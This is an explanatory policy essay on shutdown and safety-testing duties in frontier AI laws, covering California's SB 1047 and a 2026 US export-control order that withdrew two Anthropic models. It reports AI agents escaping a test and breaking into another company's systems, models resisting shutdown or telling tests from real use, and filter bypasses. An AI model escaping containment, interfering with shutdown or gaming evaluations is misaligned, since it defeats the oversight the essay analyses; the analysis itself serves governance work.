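# Kill switches and mandatory pre-deployment safety testing in frontier AI laws: what they can guarantee and where they fall short

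## What shutdown duties and testing duties ask of an AI developer

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2024, legislators in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington have passed or proposed several such laws, and two duties recur in them. One is to be able to shut the model down (popularly called a "kill switch"). The other is to test the model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards before offering it to users. Much of this is still voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk, but that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

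What either duty can achieve depends a good deal on what a model physically is, and on how many copies of it exist.

### Weights, inference and copies

An AI model is a file of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which are set during training. The developer's computers run an enormous amount of text through the model, measure how far each prediction of the next fragment was from the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After this long first stage, the developer refines the model for particular tasks, which is called post-training. The weights then stay fixed, and customers pay for inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

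Anyone who has a model's weights file and enough computers can run the model. But as Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), users of a model served online never receive that file. They send text to the servers and get text back, so whoever runs the servers can shut the model off.

Shutdown is more complicated for agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment account. Discussions of kill switches tend to blur the distinction between the model and the program that carries out its requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and an ordinary program that holds the account password sends it. That program often runs on another company's server. It may still carry out the instructions it already has after the model is stopped, and stopping the program does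 not stop the model from answering other users.

| Where it runs | Who holds the weights | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Stop it directly |
| A partner cloud | The cloud company hosts them under contract | Stop it together with the host |
| A customer's machines | Usually still the developer, with only the agent's program on the customer's side; sometimes the customer, under licence | Cut off the account or end the licence; the customer must stop what runs locally |
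| Published copies (open-weight models) | Anyone who downloaded them | Ask |
| Stolen copies | The thief, and whoever the thief passes them to | Help the authorities look |

Anthropic offers its Claude models through partner clouds such as Google's. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, divides the off-switch at a partner cloud into four procedures: slowing access down, suspending a particular customer, retiring a version of the model, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. It rates these as usable today against a customer with bad intentions, but inadequate against a highly capable adversary who can retrain the model.

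In the cases in the last two rows of the table, the developer has no kill switch. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), developers that publish their model weights or suffer a leak effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build from those weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward, provided the AI is confined to data centres. It treats finding an escaped system and keeping it from spreading as separate tasks with separate tools.

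### Being able to stop, and being told to

A law can require an AI developer to maintain a working way to shut down its system (a shutdown capability). It can also let an official order the developer to use it (a shutdown order). A law may contain either provision without the other.

One subsection of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would require developers to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down, and the next would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after a defined incident. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" but gave no official the power to order one. The EU's AI Act has a version of both the duty and the power, but the two are barely connected. Systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk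 must have a "stop" button or something like it, but Perez notes that no public authority has the power to use it. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) list a power to make providers of general-purpose models recall them from the market.

If a developer can shut a model down but no one orders it to, the developer decides when to act, and it loses money for every hour the model is off. A less obvious problem is that an order can shut down more than it covers if the developer lacks the controls to carry it out precisely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Rozenshtein recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

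Shutdown and testing duties are both uncommon. Perez reviewed forty AI-governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies, and found that seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Only three of these concern a system that is already running. The other four involve measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence.

### The five steps of a shutdown

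Computer-security teams have long handled incidents in a fixed order: detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat, and recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies this order to AI systems that have escaped human control. For judging a law, it is more useful to put the stop itself in the middle, so that a shutdown has five steps.

1. Detect the problem, and trace it to the model.
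2. Decide that the evidence justifies a stop, and how large a stop.
3. Stop the model, everywhere it is running.
4. Confirm that it has stopped.
5. Contain what it has already done, and keep it from starting again.

The later sections take their cases through this list.

A developer can fail to notice that its own agents are causing harm, even when the harm is visible to others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Harm can also come from what Perez calls drift, in which an agent takes a series of steps that each look sensible but eventually cross a line. In one experiment he cites, a simple software monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before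 they occurred.

The decision to stop a system may be the weakest part of the process in practice. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but did not happen, and 506 of those lacked legal authority. That share depends heavily on his rule of counting deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps. For physical harms and for agents, the technical means were usually missing instead. The authority of whoever orders a shutdown also has to be verifiable. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

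There are degrees of stopping a model, partly because other things depend on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would require the department to consider throttling the model, disabling one ability, suspending the model, moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, or shutting it down. The department would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Businesses that build on these models cannot do most of this themselves. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, describes companies asking for kill-switch clauses in their contracts because the machine is no longer on their premises and they cannot unplug it.

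The bill requires the company to confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, telemetry (the model's operating records), an inspection or other forensic work. Cutting the electricity, the crudest way to stop a model, can corrupt the logs that an inspector would need.

A kill switch also can't undo what the agent did before it stopped, such as sending messages, making payments and changing database records. Gruetzemacher, who is concerned with catastrophes, adds that lifting the emergency measures before removing the cause restores the conditions that produced the emergency. After an accident, removing the cause may only require disabling the channel through which agents coordinated. If a system works against its operators, he warns, dormant copies may remain on other devices.

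### Kinds of test, and kinds of tester

"Safety testing" covers at least three kinds of test. Tests of ability measure what the model can do at its best, for instance whether it can break into a hardened computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model may fail such a test only because the testers did not try hard enough, so they put effort into elicitation, such as using better prompts, adding tools, making repeated attempts and switching off safeguards. Tests of behaviour examine what the model does when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a task or interferes with an attempt to turn it off. In tests of safeguards, testers try to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it.

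The two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 show how far the results can come apart. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organizations with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the public version, was the same model behind filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. An ability test of the underlying model would give one answer for both. Whether the public could get at those abilities was a question for the safeguard tests, and the government's complaint was that somebody had found a way past the filters. The link runs the other way too: Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because ability tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. (They also report that testing has become less reliable as models learn to tell a test from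 real use.)

Who runs a safety test matters as much as what it measures. The developer has the fullest access to the model, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. An independent verifier, an outside body that checks the developer's work, has less of a stake but usually sees only what the developer lets it see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluation and legal protection for the evaluators. However, the profession is young, and the European Commission has said it will initially allow for inconsistent methods among external evaluators.

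Governments can also test models themselves, and can legally require developers to allow it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 sets out a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly creates no duty to obtain clearance.

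### What "before deployment" leaves out

A duty to test a model "before deployment" often doesn't take effect before the model can cause harm, because a developer can use the model inside the company months before selling it, or without ever selling it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. At that point, the model is past development and the organization is using it for real work.

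An internal model may also work with fewer restraints than the public version would have. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's code, change experimental code and launch training runs. They cite the chief executive of Anthropic as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Customers don't see these systems, so regulators get none of the usual signals, such as user complaints, press coverage and findings from outside researchers. An internal system can also change from week to week, with no release date to which a law could tie a test.

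A law's wording determines how far it covers a company's internal use of its models. A duty that begins when a company places a model "on the market" may not bind a company that only uses the model internally, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that experts have identified this as a potential loophole. In Kwon and Casper's comparison, the EU rules probably cover some internal use, while the statutes California and New York passed in 2025 mention it explicitly but depend on undefined words such as "extensively". A federal bill from the same year provided for no enforcement until a system was released outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and a testing duty tied to release would not have governed when that test took place.

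### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers also need a way to say which developers these duties bind, and they need it before anyone has tested anything. The usual answer is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training the model. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, which for this purpose means the weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about 4 more.

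Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and below 10²⁶, the figure California has used. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to exceed 10²⁶. The formula also matches one of the Commission's own examples, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens come to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

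The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, which makes no difference for the 400-billion-parameter model but could determine whether a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. Developers must count the computation used to generate private training data, including data they discard, so if they generate 100 samples and keep 10, all 100 count. They need not count failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. A small model can therefore inherit considerable ability from its parent and still fall below the threshold. The formula also excludes computation used at inference, although Bengio and colleagues credit it with large recent gains on hard reasoning tasks.

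Compute is a rough proxy for danger, and few who defend its use claim it is more than that. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as an initial filter for picking out models that need a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to replace both the metric and the threshold value.

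Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and 2 were above 10²⁶. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current cloud prices, and that bring in at least $500 million a year in revenue. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the Act's threshold rises when measured in operations. A model that the Act would have covered one year could fall outside it a few years later with the same abilities.

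## California's SB 1047, the first bill to require both

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them before using or selling them, and to be able to shut them down. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1, the Assembly passed a heavily amended version on August 28, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

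### What "full shutdown" covered

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any "covered model controlled by a developer" and all "covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". A covered model is one above the bill's size thresholds. A derivative is roughly a copy of a covered model, whether unmodified, lightly retrained, or combined with other software, such as the program that lets it act as an agent.

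The scope of the shutdown requirement depends mostly on the word "controlled", which the bill never defined. The word plainly covered every copy on the developer's own servers, including internal ones that customers never see. It probably also covered copies on a partner's cloud. An earlier draft expressly covered computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final text dropped those words without replacing them. It is less clear whether "controlled" covered a licensed copy on a customer's own machines, since the developer may have a right to end the licence but no technical means of stopping the machine.

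The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August text, states that the shutdown requirement doesn't cover copies other people use once a developer has released a model's weights, because the developer doesn't control those copies. Stolen copies would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

Read literally, the bill also counted a retrained copy as a derivative only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all retrained copies. This was probably a drafting error, since the summary treats any modified version as a derivative.

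### Which models, and whose

Until 2027, the bill would have covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud computing prices. A company that retrained (fine-tuned) someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

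The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing needed to fall under the bill. It would therefore have covered no known model at first, though two public models were above 10²⁶ by the April 2025 count mentioned earlier.

The committee was more worried about the fine-tuning threshold. OpenAI's documentation indicated that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. Computing scales with tokens, so for a model at the 10²⁶ line with that much training data, the fine-tuning would take about

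10²⁶ × (2 × 10⁵) / (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about one twenty-millionth of the threshold at which responsibility would have passed to whoever did the fine-tuning. The original developer would have had to consider almost every dangerous modification that others might make. The committee doubted that this was possible, and its remedy was to let the state adjust the threshold as evidence came in.

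### The duties in order

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill didn't prescribe how to build this capability, set a time limit beyond "promptly", or require a drill. A developer carrying out a shutdown had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

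The bill also required the developer to write a "safety and security protocol", its term for a safety framework. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain how that procedure dealt with later modifications, and describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol and publish a redacted copy. The Attorney General could request the full version.

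Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a human did it; and comparably grave harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count. The developer had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, put safeguards in place, and take care that people could trace the model's actions back to the model.

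The bill also barred developers from releasing or using a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

"Use" included work inside the company, except for training, "reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance. This covers internal deployment more clearly than the undefined word "extensively" in later statutes. Because of the evaluation exception, the bar on use would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, but the security and shutdown duties still would have if the models met the thresholds.

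The bill required the developer to file a statement of compliance within 30 days of putting the model into use, and every year after that. The developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The bill also barred retaliation against employees who took concerns to the state.

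These duties covered the five steps of a shutdown unevenly. The tracing and reporting rules would have helped with detection. The developer would have decided when to stop, under conditions it had written itself. The bill's clearest requirement was for the stop itself. It did not require the developer to prove afterwards that every copy had stopped, and an annual auditor would have checked only that a switch existed, though perhaps nobody had ever used it. The bill also had no specific rules for cleaning up what an agent had already done or for deciding when a model could restart.

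### The second switch, at the data centre

SB 1047 put a separate shutdown duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. A cluster counted if fast networking joined its machines and it could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about twelve days, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a computing cluster had to identify the customer and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to shut down any resources being used "to train or operate models under the customer's control".

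The duty on cluster operators could reach models that the developer's own switch could not. If a company downloaded published weights and ran them on a very large rented cluster, the original developer had no duty to stop that copy, but the cluster's operator had to be able to shut it down. However, running a model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so a customer who rented only enough to run a copy would usually not have triggered the operator's duty.

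The bill also did not specify when an operator should use its kill switch. The Legislature's April 2024 draft had included the phrase "the event of an emergency", but the final version included no condition.

### What a violation would have cost

Developers faced fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. But these fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Cluster operators faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations, which is not much of a deterrent to a large cloud company.

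A developer that never built a shutdown capability would therefore have paid no fine until something went wrong. It is less clear whether the state could have acted earlier in other ways. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the Attorney General as unable to sue until critical harm had happened or was imminent. But the bill also let the Attorney General seek an injunction and did not state that condition. Anthropic (2024) complained to Newsom that the Attorney General could still use this power to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred.

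The text supports Anthropic's reading, though with a practical limit. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. He notes that the August amendments removed "full shutdown" and deletion from the list of remedies a court could order. A judge might still have ordered a company to stop running a model, but no official could have done so alone.

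### How the shutdown clause changed

Developers and users of open-weight models objected to the shutdown clause from early on. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, argued in April that developers would have to build in full shutdown and might be liable for uses they couldn't control, which would discourage them from publishing weights. The legislature rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" three times.

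| Version | What had to stop | Published copies |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | The model and "all copies and derivative models" on computers that "a person" holds or controls | Unclear, because the text doesn't say which person |
| June 5 | The same, but only on computers of the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for copies under an open licence | Excluded, in wording that is hard to follow |
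| June 20 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Apparently excluded, but "a covered model" has no such limit |
| August (final) | Training, plus models and derivatives the developer controls | Excluded |

Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, had insisted in May that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. The April wording didn't make that obvious, so the objection was fair at the time. The June 5 exception covered access under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", in effect an open licence that anyone can take up. CalChamber called it difficult to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly committee then replaced it and assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

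Even so, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued after the June changes that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings hesitates to call this a misrepresentation. Copies counted as derivatives, which had to be shut down only if the developer controlled them. But until the August text settled the question, the unqualified phrase "a covered model" could still be read to include a model whose weights were public.

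The change made it possible to comply with the duty but clearly weakened it. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, points out that open-weight models cannot meet the safety need behind the clause, and that their developers got an exception for that reason. Developers could not have recalled the copies, so the alternative was to control the decision to publish through the testing duty. For an open-weight model, the assessment before release was the last point at which the bill could have prevented harm.

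SB 1047 might have prevented a good deal of harm. Brookings cites evidence that people could strip the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well have found it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities. The bill would not have required open-weight developers to put a remote switch in every download, as they claimed, but it could have made publishing riskier for them.

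### Would a developer have had to prove a negative?

Many opponents argued that SB 1047 demanded proof of safety that no test can provide. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a statement from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, objected that companies would have to certify a model as safe before they began testing it. Caltech researchers quoted by Brookings called it "virtually impossible" to reach the certainty they thought the bill required.

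Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 300 independent attempts. A tester can then be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this limit applies only to the prompts and tools tested, not to what the model could do after better elicitation or some cheap fine-tuning.

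The April draft came close to requiring developers to prove a negative. Before training a model, a developer could claim an exemption from most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The exemption was optional, and a developer that couldn't claim it could still train the model under the full set of duties. CalChamber therefore misdescribed the draft when it called this a catch-22 in which a developer had to test a model before it was allowed to train it. But the full duties included a protocol naming tests that would be sufficient to exclude the same possibility, so a developer without the exemption still faced the same problem.

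Amendments then removed most of this. On June 5 the standard became "reasonable assurance", which under the bill's text "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The committee removed the exemption later that month. In August, amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and required developers to record their tests before deployment rather than specify them before training. The Chamber of Progress objection about certifying an untested model does not apply to the final bill.

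"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. It shifts the question from what the model can do to how the developer behaved. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive. A developer that tested rigorously but still missed something would have had a defence.

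That answers the objection for the duties to test and to add safeguards. It answers it less completely for the ban on release, which applied if there "is" an unreasonable risk and did not mention how much care the developer had taken to find out. Courts might have read the two standards together, but a cautious company lawyer would have noticed that a jury would judge the risk knowing that a catastrophe had happened.

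Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California, objected that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations on which the bill depended were "significantly underdeveloped" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Their objection still applies to the amended bill. If nobody knows how to test well, comparing a company's protocols with those of other companies mostly shows that they are all doing the same thing. Brookings concludes that the move to reasonable care probably meant less rigour in safety and more legal certainty, which seems right.

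### Who supported it, and who thought it was for Washington

The strongest endorsement came from two pioneers of modern AI, along with a law professor and the co-author of the field's standard textbook. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". It stressed that the bill required no licence or government permission to train or release a model, and imposed no automatic liability after a catastrophe. Companies would assess their own risks, as several had already promised to do voluntarily. For anyone worried about commercial pressure, this self-assessment is also the bill's weakness.

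Anthropic was the most equivocal supporter. After the August amendments, it told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was not certain. It most valued a fairly modest provision that would have made companies adopt a safety framework and be honest about it. At the time, companies could publish a framework and then mislead the public about whether they followed it. Anthropic thought detailed rules should wait, perhaps two or three years, until the industry had established what works.

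Other developers opposed the bill. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Lofgren and Eshoo agreed that this was a federal matter. They added that developers could publish dangerous models from another state and Californians would still download them, so controlling the physical materials needed for weapons was a better defence. The professors had already replied to part of this argument. They said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, and few large companies would give up that market. Their reply doesn't cover a developer with no business there. The case for federal regulation also depended on Congress acting, and Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 2026.

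### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also accepted that a state law might be justified without one from Congress.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection has some merit, because a small model can inherit abilities from a larger one that trained it, and the state could not have lowered SB 1047's $100 million floor without new legislation. But it is an argument for a wider bill. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's irritation that Newsom faulted SB 1047 both for not going far enough and for going too far.

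Later events have also weakened it. The models behind the two alarms of summer 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, came from the largest developers. The experts Newsom convened after the veto, including Li, favoured thresholds in the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions". Of his objections, this one has held up worst. Setting matters a great deal when a model screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but much less for the harms in SB 1047, because a general-purpose chatbot that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever it runs. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, which a list of high-risk uses would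 probably have left out.

Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. That was a reasonable position in 2024. Wiener himself had written that existing models couldn't do the things the bill addressed and that the next generation probably couldn't either, and the committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Evidence soon came from tests of models' biological-weapons capabilities, which led several developers to add safeguards in 2025.

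Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Like SB 1047, it uses training compute as one of the criteria for which developers it covers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis noted that, in a large difference from SB 1047, developers would have no duty to maintain the ability to shut a model down. Newsom came back to the idea in 2026.

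## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

No official could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models within a day. It had no kill-switch law to rely on and instead used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to let the public use a model this capable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

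Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a cloud provider of its models, tested Fable 5 that week and found prompts that got past its cybersecurity filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about this almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

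Accounts differ on what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Either way, Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and kept the models running. White House adviser David Sacks, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

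The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at about 8:50, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice whose time stamp appears to be in UTC. Amazon's cloud service announced at about 9:26 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a similar copy, IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) meanwhile ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order and about an hour after the status page announced the suspension.

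The government gave its notice in writing, though news reports and law firms' summaries differ on this point. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, records that a letter arrived, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. The government made its 1 p.m. demand and presented its evidence of a bypass orally. Several accounts also link the 90-minute deadline to the letter, but if the call came at 1 p.m., that deadline had expired nearly three hours before the letter arrived.

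### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The letter did not order a shutdown. Its licence requirement also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

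To comply without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship or residence status of everyone sending a request. An internet address or credit card doesn't establish that, and a business customer may be passing on requests from thousands of its own users. Anthropic had no check for this in place, and the order took effect immediately, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. A similar order in the future might therefore cut off fewer people, though users would give up some privacy.

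The order was also narrower than a shutdown because it did not stop Anthropic's American employees from running the models, so much of the company's internal use could continue.

The order had wide effects outside Anthropic. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own software also lost access. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order fit awkwardly with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier. The memorandum said that no company should be able to disable AI the US military depends on, yet the government had made a company do much the same to America's allies.

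### Is an answer from a model an export?

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally changes export rules through a public process. It can also send a single company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that immediately requires it to have a licence for a particular item. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

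The main legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet exports anything. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 probably involves no such release, because the user never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 BIS wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

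Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away some of the technology. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs even though engineers can, with difficulty, work back from them to the source code, so the mere possibility of extracting something valuable has not been enough to trigger the rule before.

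Commerce could also argue that particular answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary to develop a cyberattack tool. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but it would make only some answers exports, and Lutnick's letter covered both models as a whole without identifying any answers. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would have reached only the foreign employees who handle them.

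One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a set list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons and named no such use. Lutnick also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements to consult other agencies and give public notice. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer explains the usual practice with such letters but doesn't settle what the emerging-technology statute requires.

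Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software, but that defence would have been hard to reconcile with its strongest argument, that its users never receive the software.

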